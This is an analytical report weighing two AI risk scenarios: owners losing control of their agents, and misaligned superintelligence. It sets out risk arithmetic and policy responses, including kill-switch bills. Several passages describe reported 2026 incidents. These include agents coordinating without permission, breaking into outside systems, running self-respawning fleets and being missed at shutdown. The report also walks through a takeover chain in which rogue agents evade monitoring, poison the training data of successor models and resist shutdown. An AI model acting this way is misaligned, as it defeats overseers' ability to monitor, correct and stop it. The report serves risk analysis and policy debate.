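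Cotra's story takes place inside an AI company because that is where rogue agents would find the newest models and plenty of computing power. She gave the details in *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. It has four links:

1. Some agents obtain the access of an ordinary employee. They use it to start more agents, with monitoring switched off, that no person launched or knows about. There might be 100 of these, or 10,000.
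2. The company finishes training a new model every few weeks. The rogue agents contact each one and tell it how to join them. If they have got further into the company's systems, they tamper with its training data so that it favours them from the start.
3. The company gives these models more and more of its research and security work. The rogue group uses them to weaken the monitoring, and gradually comes to decide what the company builds.
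4. By then governments and armies depend on the company's models, so whoever controls the models could seize power by force.

The agents don't have to want power at the start. In July they wanted only a passing score, but Cotra thinks they would have launched a separate colony of agents to work on cheating if they had found an easy way to do it. She suggests that such a colony could evolve to work mainly on keeping itself going. Groups that put effort into surviving would presumably outlast groups that didn't, but this is one of the weaker points in the story because a colony formed to cheat on a test might also just stop when the test ended.

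| Link | What has happened so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents get a lasting foothold in an AI company | Agents coordinated without permission and gained administrator control of some systems, but there is no known case of agents secretly launching others and keeping them running | Partly observed |
| Newer models join them | Agents running on a different model used what earlier agents had left behind, but there is no known case of deliberate recruitment or poisoned training data | Partly observed |
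| They gain influence over the company's work | Companies are handing research to agents, but there is no known case of rogue agents steering it | Conjectural |
| They gain power over institutions that depend on the company's AI | Governments and armies use AI, but there is no known case of rogue agents gaining power through it | Conjectural |

The first link has the most substantial evidence. According to Cotra, the agents her team studied lacked permission to launch more agents, but the ones that took over OpenAI's research computers on 19 July might have had it. Those agents were too "loud" to last long.

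Patel doubted that a lack of ability held the agents back. He quoted Hugging Face's technical report, which described a "self-respawning fleet" on 11 of the company's machines that would have survived an attempt to delete the individual programs. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild a core cluster. Keeping programs running on a victim's machines this way is impressive, but it is not the same as running an independent copy of the model.

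### A forecast about the first link

Cotra said that if agents could not already set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment, they would quite likely be able to within six months (by about the end of February 2027), unless companies' security improved dramatically. She added that how hard this would be depends on each company's defences, which she lacked the expertise and visibility to judge fully.

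This forecast covers what agents will be able to do. It does not predict what they will do, or that a takeover will happen by February. Cotra had invited some confusion by writing that, compared with the cheating people knew about six months earlier, the July attack felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. Some readers took this as a timetable and asked what the mechanism could be. She then expanded the passage to explain the chain of events. The 50% describes how far the agents' behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. It is not a probability or a date, and she says only that a takeover from there is plausible.

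It is doubtful even as a measure of distance. The agents covered the first half by behaving worse, but the second half also depends on how much work companies delegate to AI and how far armies rely on their models, so another jump in deceptiveness would not by itself put an AI in charge of anything.

Cotra's reasons for expecting better concealment are stronger. The agents in July barely thought about people, which she considers one of the most comforting facts about the attack. But she suspects this was only because the paper they had read described an automated scorer. If it had instead described METR's practice of having people read transcripts to check for cheating, the agents would probably have tried to fool people. She imagines them reading staff messages on Slack to see whether anyone had noticed them, and telling one another to keep quiet. That would not obviously have been harder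 than what they did. Nobody can test her suspicion by re-running the main model, because OpenAI has locked it away.

### Control that owners give away

In the third link, the rogue agents gain influence mostly because the company is already giving its work to AI. Piper describes this delegation as deliberate and argues that it reduces oversight by design. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also reports that the share of its research computing power used to run models for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. Piper writes, "There simply isn't enough human attention available" to monitor as many AI researchers as the companies hope to run.

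Piper imagines a person in charge of such a laboratory. She receives an AI-written report on the next generation of models, and another arrives before she has finished reading it. According to the summaries, two years' work took two weeks. She can't easily tell whether that is true, because even leading experts don't understand the lines of research. The current models make the important decisions about their successors, because those decisions have become too complicated for people to follow without the models' help.

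Commercial pressure makes it unlikely that any one company will hold back from automating AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's securities filing to mean that Anthropic has made automated AI research the core of its business plan and claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

A company that delegates work to AI agents still has control in an important sense if it can stop them and reassign the work. But it needs to know when to do so, and in Piper's laboratory that knowledge also comes from AI. The July investigation, which relied on AI to read the transcripts, was a small example. Cotra says that even noticeably bad work would not have exposed a dishonest model, because these agents make odd mistakes all the time. A rogue deployment could tamper with the agents that investigate it, and people would probably attribute the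 results to ordinary sloppiness.

In this version, a company could lose control of its AI without the AI escaping, because the company could keep every off switch and still have no good way to tell when to use one.

### How fast is the handover going?

How long owners have to notice a problem depends partly on how much AI is speeding up AI research. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They measured improvement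 using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores.

Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

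Outsiders can't check the most important parts. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The result is more credible because it was unexpected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July attack, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The acceleration shows up in unreleased models, and Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released ones could see a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

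Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training method. If each had contributed half of the old growth and only efficiency then sped up, efficiency would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra inferred this from the published figures, as she had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted parts.

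Efficiency gains come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, and the speed of progress rises with the square root of each. Tripling that speed with the same computing power therefore takes nine times the labour. Her own range for the increase in labour needed is four to nine times. She settles on about ten after allowing for the easy ideas running out, as if each researcher did ten days' work in a day. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. If faster progress led to still faster progress, she says, a "naive extrapolation" would predict superintelligence within a year.

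Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers had become so productive would also buy more computing power for their experiments. In a similar model with slightly different weights, tripling labour alone makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast, while tripling computing power for experiments as well makes it three times as fast. When Tadepalli counts the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but computing power for experiments is a separate input in these models. The objection weakens the naive extrapolation considerably, because labour can grow as fast as AI improves, but computing power can grow only as fast as companies buy and install chips.

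Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", so it was not saying that AI had already doubled the pace.

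Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that even the company's earlier models, those of 15 July, had crossed it. It also agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. A company can develop AI very quickly without having any rogue agents, but if it does have them, it has less time to find them.

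### Who would keep the machines running?

AI runs on chips that people make, in buildings that people supply with electricity and cooling. An AI that killed these people would soon lose power, and one that only frightened them might lose it sooner, because they could shut it off. This is the sensible part of Gyges's argument that people can simply unplug the AI.

That argument is weaker against Cotra's chain than against an open attack. For the first three links, the company keeps paying the electricity bill, either because it doesn't know about the rogue agents or because they are hidden among agents doing valuable work. To unplug them, it has to find them or switch everything off, and in July OpenAI missed one version of a model it was trying to shut down.

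A ruler depends on power-station workers for electricity. The workers could in principle bring the ruler down, but they would have to agree to do it, act together and accept the consequences. A group of AI systems with influence over a government could depend on people in a similar way, giving instructions through officials who didn't know where the instructions came from.

The objection does mean that some versions of the last step would take much longer. Cotra describes armies of drones commanded by AI, and robots that build and manufacture around the clock. Patel expects robots to be widely used perhaps in the 2030s or 2040s. Until robots like these exist, a rogue AI needs people to keep it running, so killing them all would be self-defeating. Cotra concedes that more time gives people more chances to notice a hidden group, though she thinks the group could wait.

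Rogue agents might also move outside the company by stealing a copy of their own model or running an openly available one on badly protected computers. Patel compares clearing them out to getting rid of mosquitoes in Florida. Cotra worries less about this than about a foothold inside the company, because the newest models are there and computing power is much harder to get elsewhere.

### Learning from incidents

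The chain could also break at the beginning. OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their precautions after the July attack. Cotra's forecast makes an exception for dramatic improvements in security, so owners could prevent what it predicts by making them.

Cotra replies that a company trying to train out cheating can end up rewarding the cheating it doesn't catch. Suppose that 100 training runs involve cheating and a monitor catches 90. If the company throws out those 90 and trains on the rest, it includes the ten that the monitor missed, and so rewards the kind of cheating its monitor can't see. Something similar can happen on a larger scale if a company scraps a model that misbehaves and adjusts the training until the problem no longer shows. Cotra would rather the company removed the tasks that reward cheating.

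This is a real difficulty, but it applies more to using monitors in training than to ordinary security. Revoking a stolen credential doesn't teach a model to hide, and neither does limiting which accounts can launch new agents, which would make the first link considerably harder. The greater worry is that companies may not take such steps before something goes wrong, as OpenAI failed to do in July.

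### How quickly would institutions follow?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative, think it will keep improving quickly, and take automated AI research seriously enough to be starting an organisation to measure it. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast society changes. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials still take years. They think many AI executives, and even some of the industry's strongest critics, assume a superintelligence would remove such obstacles.

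If they are right, the fourth link will take much longer than the others, because ministries and armies have to buy a system, test it and reorganise around it before they depend on it. Cotra answers that a country may eventually need AI strategists and drone armies to stay competitive. Fear of a rival can certainly make an army adopt AI faster, but it is less clear that it would have the same effect on a tax office.

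The third link has fewer such obstacles, since a company needs hardly anyone's permission to give its own agents more research to do. METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Here Kapoor and colleagues argue instead that there is a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

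This is compatible with METR's finding. Anthropic could double its pace with people choosing the questions and judging the results while agents do the parts that a program can check. Those people would be well placed to notice if the research took a strange direction. Piper expects people to have less contact with the research as agents take over the choosing and judging too. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly with better models. If the reviewers start accepting the papers, companies will have less reason to keep people choosing questions and judging results.

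## How can the likelihood of the two dangers be compared?

A takeover that began with a company losing track of its agents would belong to both pictures, so anyone comparing their likelihoods has to decide where to count it. They also have to decide what "more likely" means. Someone who says that owners losing control of private AI is more likely than a misaligned superintelligence could be making any of four claims:

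- Owners lose control of AI more often.
- A catastrophe is more likely to happen that way within a given period.
- That danger has the greater expected harm, which is the harm each outcome would do multiplied by its probability.
- The evidence for it is better.

A danger with no precedent may still be more likely to cause a catastrophe than one with many. For example, a town beside a volcano may have had many kitchen fires and no recorded eruptions, but an eruption may be more likely to destroy it.

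For AI, the claim about frequency is clearly true, since companies' agents broke into outside systems several times in 2026 and nobody has built a superintelligence. The claim about evidence is partly true. But the five-step argument for the owner-control picture depends on the claim about catastrophe.

### An example with invented numbers

If ten firms run powerful AI and each independently has a 3% chance per year of a serious loss of control, the chance that all ten avoid one in a given year is 0.97 to the power of ten, or about 74%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 26% a year.

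The risk of catastrophe also depends on how many of these failures become catastrophes. Call that share *c*, and call each firm's yearly chance of a failure *p*. For *n* firms over *T* years:

risk of catastrophe = 1 − (1 − *p* × *c*)^(*n* × *T*)

If *c* is 2%, each firm has a 0.06% chance of causing a catastrophe in any one year. Ten firms over ten years make 100 such chances, so the ten-year risk is 1 − 0.9994^100, or about 5.8%. If *c* is 1%, the risk is about 3.0%.

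Suppose there is a 5% chance that a misaligned superintelligence causes a catastrophe in the same ten years. (This might combine a 25% chance that somebody builds one with a 20% chance of disaster if they do.) Owners' failures are then the likelier danger if *c* is above (1 − 0.95^(1/100)) / 0.03, or about 1.7%, so they would rank first at 2% and second at 1%. Nobody can tell 1% from 2% for something that has never happened, so we could rank the two dangers confidently only if their probabilities were much further apart.

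Other assumptions matter too. In this table, 2% of failures become catastrophes unless the row says otherwise.

| Version of the example | Years with at least one failure | Ten-year risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26% | 5.8% |
| Only 1% of failures become catastrophes | 26% | 3.0% |
| A hundred firms instead of ten | 95% | 45% |
| All ten firms always fail together, but each failure has its own 2% chance | 3% | 5.4% |
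| All ten always fail together, with a 50% chance that this becomes a catastrophe | 3% | 14% |

The row with a hundred firms probably exaggerates the risk, because the extra firms would mostly be smaller ones whose failures could do less damage. The last two rows are about correlated failures. If all ten firms rent the same model, one fault could affect them all at once. Failures would then happen in far fewer years, which might make the firms look safer, but the risk of catastrophe would hardly change. The risk would rise if simultaneous failures overwhelmed the people responding to them. In this example, it rises once a joint failure has more than about a 20% chance of becoming a catastrophe.

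Permanence mostly affects expected harm. Suppose that a catastrophe caused by owners would kill a million people, and that one caused by a superintelligence would kill all eight billion. With probabilities of 5.8% and 5%, the expected deaths are 58,000 and 400 million. The superintelligence's expected death toll would still be higher if its catastrophe were a thousand times less likely. This is a good reason to take small chances of extinction seriously, but it also means that a poorly supported guess about extinction can outweigh everything else. Some catastrophes caused by owners might be permanent too. If one in ten were, the ten-year chance of a permanent one would be about 0.6%.

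The two estimates may also include some of the same cases. Suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points for superintelligence are takeovers that begin with an owner's failure, and that the 5.8% for owners' failures already includes them. Adding 5.8 to 5 gives 10.8%, but the combined risk is only about 8.8%. The ranking also depends on which danger the shared cases count towards. Owners' failures are the more likely danger if the shared cases count only as owners' failures (5.8% to 3%), but the less likely one if they count only as superintelligence (3.8% to 5%).

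### What the published estimates measure

Real estimates differ in what they count as a catastrophe and in the deadline they set for it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, published his estimate in September 2026, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered the question below. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports an expert panel's views. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in three rounds, showing them one another's anonymous answers between rounds so they could revise their own.

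| Who and when | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2050 | Median 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, 5% if it is rapid |
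| The same panel | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Misaligned AI causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | Mean about 17% |
| The same experts | Competition to develop and release AI causes harm on that scale | 2030 | Mean about 17% |

Hubinger's figure, a 10% chance that AI kills humanity within ten years, is the closest to an estimate for the superintelligence picture. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about future systems that could improve themselves. If his 10% replaced the invented 5% in the example, the ranking would flip at about 3.5%. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the same ten-year risk at one in three in October, according to EconoTimes' *Alex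 Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

Most other personal estimates are harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of extinction at 50%, with no date, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which quotes him, calls "doom" a catch-all that also covers people using AI as a weapon.

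The researchers' median of 5% has no deadline, so the gap between Hubinger and the typical researcher is even larger than the difference between the two numbers. But the researchers varied widely, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. The survey asked about such outcomes in four ways, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that three of the medians were 5% and the other was 10%. Those medians are reassuringly close, but larger changes in how people are asked, or in who is asked, can change the answers far more. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "one in so many". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject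 at Harvard gave a median answer of between 40% and 60% to an adapted version of the researchers' question.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey of AI researchers, which found that more than half favour slowing or stopping frontier development. A person could hold that policy view at almost any estimate of the risk. All the estimates in the table except Hubinger's predate the July break-in. A survey of US national security practitioners also closed before the break-in, and its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure the year's incidents would have influenced the answers, according to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*.

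### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

The experts that Saeri and colleagues questioned gave misaligned AI and competition almost the same chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. They thought pragmatic precautions by companies and governments would lower the chance to about 9% for misalignment and 7% for competition. These estimates may not mean that the two pictures are equally likely, or that owners' failures are slightly easier to prevent.

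The categories don't match the two pictures, because misalignment doesn't require superintelligence and competition includes rivalry between states. One risk could also lead to the other, and Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated, so the figures shouldn't be added together. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, so different people produced the two numbers. The full scale, published by MIT FutureTech, puts a $100 billion loss with no deaths in the same grade as a threat to humanity's existence.

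The figures also look high compared with the Forecasting Research Institute's. Its experts' median answers imply roughly a 16% chance, by 2031, of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher chance, 21.5%, to a catastrophe by 2030 from AI with dangerous capabilities alone, even though their scale required a million deaths or another extreme outcome, such as a total surveillance state. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that worried experts may be more willing to answer such surveys.

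An older analysis, entered in a 2023 contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided catastrophes by whether people had lost control of AI. It assumed that somebody would develop AI with roughly human-level general abilities by 2070. It estimated a 5.7% chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe through loss of control and a 6.0% chance through other routes, which included nuclear war and engineered pandemics made worse by AI that people still controlled. For recoverable catastrophes, the estimates were 3.3% and 10.9%. These figures combined a few public forecasts with a lot of guesswork by the writers. They also don't compare the two pictures in this report, because both involve loss of control.

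Still, the analysis illustrates how a ranking can depend on the size of the catastrophe. Loss of control was well behind the other routes for recoverable catastrophes but almost level for unrecoverable ones. The ranking of the two pictures may depend on size too. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the smaller event, forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. The errors, at least, sound like owners' failures. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the 2023 question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and what the most likely cause would be. Rogue AI was the cause given in 88% of the answers, and organisational failures in only 1%. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people have written,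 so this is evidence about the literature more than about the risk.

None of these sources gives a probability for a catastrophe caused by owners' failures that can be compared with Hubinger's figure. Anyone who claims to know which danger is more likely is therefore relying on their own estimate for at least one of them.

### What small incidents can show

A record of incidents would help us estimate *p*, the chance that a firm has a failure, but it would help much less with *c*, the share of failures that become catastrophes. We would need to see about 175 serious failures in a row without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that *c* was below 1.7%, the value at which the ranking of the two dangers reverses. (If *c* were 1.7%, the chance of 175 failures without a catastrophe would be 0.983^175, or about 5%.) The ten firms in the example have about three failures per decade, so 175 failures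 would take almost 600 years.

Counting smaller incidents doesn't shorten the wait. If break-ins like the one in July counted as serious, each firm might have one every other year. But a smaller share of them would become catastrophes, and the ranking of the two dangers would flip if that share were about 0.1%. Ruling out a share that high would take about 2,900 incidents without a catastrophe, which at five a year is again almost 600 years. The calculation also assumes that AI wouldn't change in that time.

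Seismologists estimate how often large earthquakes happen from the number of small ones. They can do this because the same process produces both, and in most regions earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. There is no reason to expect such a steady relationship between small and large AI incidents. Developers replace their models every few months, and people change their behavior in response to incidents. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

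One incident is enough to show that something is possible. The July break-in showed that hundreds of agents can organise themselves without permission, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted before. An incident can also show how close things came to being worse. Since 1979, the US nuclear regulator has studied reactor incidents by estimating the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and let the core be damaged. That works because engineers know what the safeguards are and roughly how often each one fails. We can list some of the things that kept the July break-in from becoming a catastrophe, such as that the agents were only trying to get a passing score and that Hugging Face could lock them out, but nobody knows how often these would fail to hold.

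Incidents are least informative about an AI that behaves well while it waits for a chance to act, since its record would look the same as a safe system's. This is one reason the evidence for the owner-control picture is better, but it is not evidence about which catastrophe is more likely. It also means that if companies report fewer incidents next year, the cause will be hard to identify. Their agents may be behaving better, the companies may be looking less carefully, or the agents may have learned not to get caught.

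## What would each picture have companies and governments do?

Legislators can't wait until anyone knows which catastrophe is more likely, and a measure aimed at one may do little about the other. If the owner-control picture is right, a ban on superintelligence would leave the dangerous systems running, since companies and their customers already have them. Audits and fines might make a company more careful without stopping it from building a superintelligence, which would be fatal if the superintelligence picture is right.

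A wrong choice would also be hard to reverse. Klonick cites cookie notices on websites. People know the notices achieve fairly little, but they persist because replacing a rule is much harder than starting from scratch. She worries that Congress will make a similar mistake with AI by regulating the machine instead of the company.

### Treating AI companies as ordinary firms

Klonick would treat AI companies as firms that sometimes cut corners. They would have to report incidents, let independent auditors examine their testing and containment, pay for harm to third parties, and meet security standards when they test their models for dangerous abilities. These rules would have to cover internal deployment, where the July break-in began.

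A case from Australia suggests why governments might not want to leave incident reporting to the companies. In June an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, the country's public health system. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later, OpenAI published a list of incidents that omitted this one.

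In late June the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would make developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). California requires a report when a loss of control injures or kills someone, which none of the 2026 break-ins is known to have done. The original version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from imposing new reporting and audit duties, but one of its sponsors now proposes to let stricter state laws stand.

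A company can report a problem only after noticing it, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January break-in. Audits could help companies notice problems sooner. An auditor at OpenAI in early July could have learned, by asking a few questions, that the company wasn't running its reasoning monitors on some of its riskiest tests, though the auditor probably wouldn't have found the unknown flaw in the software service.

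Liability gives owners a reason to find such gaps themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan support it, and Porcaro would make companies pay no matter how careful they had been. But liability only works if somebody sues. Hugging Face thanked OpenAI, and two of Anthropic's victims didn't know they were victims until Anthropic told them. Görgen does report that a legal advocacy organisation has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law. Liability also gets weaker as the harm grows, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and no one could enforce it after human extinction.

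Klonick's list is mostly about developers, but an operator can also lose control of an agent. Scott Shambaugh, for example, couldn't find out who owned the agent that attacked him in a blog post. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the government's standards institute to develop ways to track agents, verify who built and runs them, and revoke their access. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, lists the act among several bills that have made little progress.

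People who hold the superintelligence picture have no particular reason to oppose any of this, but they would say it does nothing to stop a company from building a superintelligence.

### Stopping before superintelligence

ControlAI wants an international ban on developing superintelligence, and Miotti renewed the call after the July break-in. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban in the United States. In mid-September, his was one of three AI bills in the Senate with no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

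Miotti's comparison with biological weapons is less encouraging than he probably intended. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning them, which took effect in 1975, but secretly kept running the weapons programme that caused the anthrax leak of 1979. The treaty had no inspectors who might have found the programme. A ban on superintelligence might be easier to check, because training a frontier model takes data centres that are hard to hide. But it would be harder to define what is banned, because nobody has seen a superintelligence, and the ban would have to stop companies at some measurable point well before one existed.

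Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a series of such points on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on a limit and exceed it only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

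They suggested *perplexity* as a shared measure of progress. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text by giving each possible next word a probability. Perplexity measures how uncertain it is on average. If the model typically gives the correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower scores. Researchers often use its logarithm instead, called *loss*, which is about 2.1 in this example.

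OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's perplexity scores the week before, even though this gave competitors a clearer picture. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. It also quoted a METR employee who wasn't sure perplexity was the right one but preferred it to a limit on computing power. Companies have been getting much more out of the same computing power, so a limit on computing power alone would hold them back less and less.

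Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with the equivalent figures for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, and offered to collaborate. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores the reinforcement learning that comes later. Companies could easily game it. Such a limit would also push them to do more reinforcement learning.

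The last of these looks especially serious after July. OpenAI's training had rewarded agents for going out of bounds to complete tasks. A limit that led companies to do more such training could make their models more dangerous without changing the official number.

The proposal is also unfinished. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check that companies respect it, or the penalty for exceeding it. They did want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, a condition that anyone worried about owners could support. MIRI would presumably object that a system waiting for a chance to act against people would pass any demonstration of safeguards.

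Altman and Brockman want shared rules because a cautious company may otherwise fall behind. After an agent escaped from a training sandbox in September, OpenAI suspended the training and testing of its strongest models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Many of its competitors' staff seem to agree about the problem. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary, Fortune (2026) reported.

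### Would a kill switch help?

The two pictures conflict most obviously over the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Moran and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would apply to companies that offer customers AI trained with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

These companies would have to keep the ability to suspend an account, cut off all users or shut a system down. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. Incidents would include an AI resisting shutdown or hiding its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million in damage. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director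 of national intelligence. The department could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of a violation, and up to ten times that for each day it disobeyed an emergency order.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lieu will hold their fourth-highest post in the House, so a new version might have a better chance of passing, though the president could still veto it. In September the Senate blocked a similar bill from John Kennedy, a Republican.

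Klonick objects that a kill switch solves the problem of a machine that is too powerful, and OpenAI had described the break-in as that kind of problem. In July, OpenAI could have stopped its agents but didn't know it needed to.

The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports, and the attack began in a test. Someone could argue that an agent on another company's servers has left the test, but the bill doesn't settle this. The bill also might not have covered the models involved. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never offered to customers. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out in 2026, so on a literal reading of the revenue rule it wouldn't count until 2027.

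The dates probably explain the poor fit. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The break-in gave the bill publicity, but its sponsors can hardly have designed the bill in response to it.

The bill's supporters reply that a shutdown helps no matter what has gone wrong. One supporter, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says that no law guarantees a company can shut down a system that malfunctions, causes serious harm or slips out of human control. The events of July give this some support. OpenAI's staff thought they had shut down the whole family of models that led the attack, but later found one they had missed. A practice run would have had a good chance of finding it earlier. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut a system down but doesn't mention practising, so the best argument for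 it actually supports a stricter bill that requires practice too.

The department would also have to consider requiring steps short of a shutdown, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work to a backup or an earlier model. A backup matters a lot in the owner-control picture, where a business may hesitate to stop its agents because it has no other way to operate. Having a backup also partly addresses the concern in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). If a hospital or an airport depended on an AI system and had no fallback, switching the system off could do more harm than leaving it on.

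In the superintelligence picture, a shutdown switch is least reliable when people most need it. Semafor notes that clever models can respond to the threat of shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that researchers have already caught models trying all three. A switch could still help earlier, for example against a small rogue deployment. Bill Gates told NBC that AI hasn't reached the point where it grabs computers and can't be shut down, and that he would rather have mandatory monitoring. Monitoring would have helped more than a switch in July. But if legislators require a switch only once an AI can resist shutdown, they will be too late.

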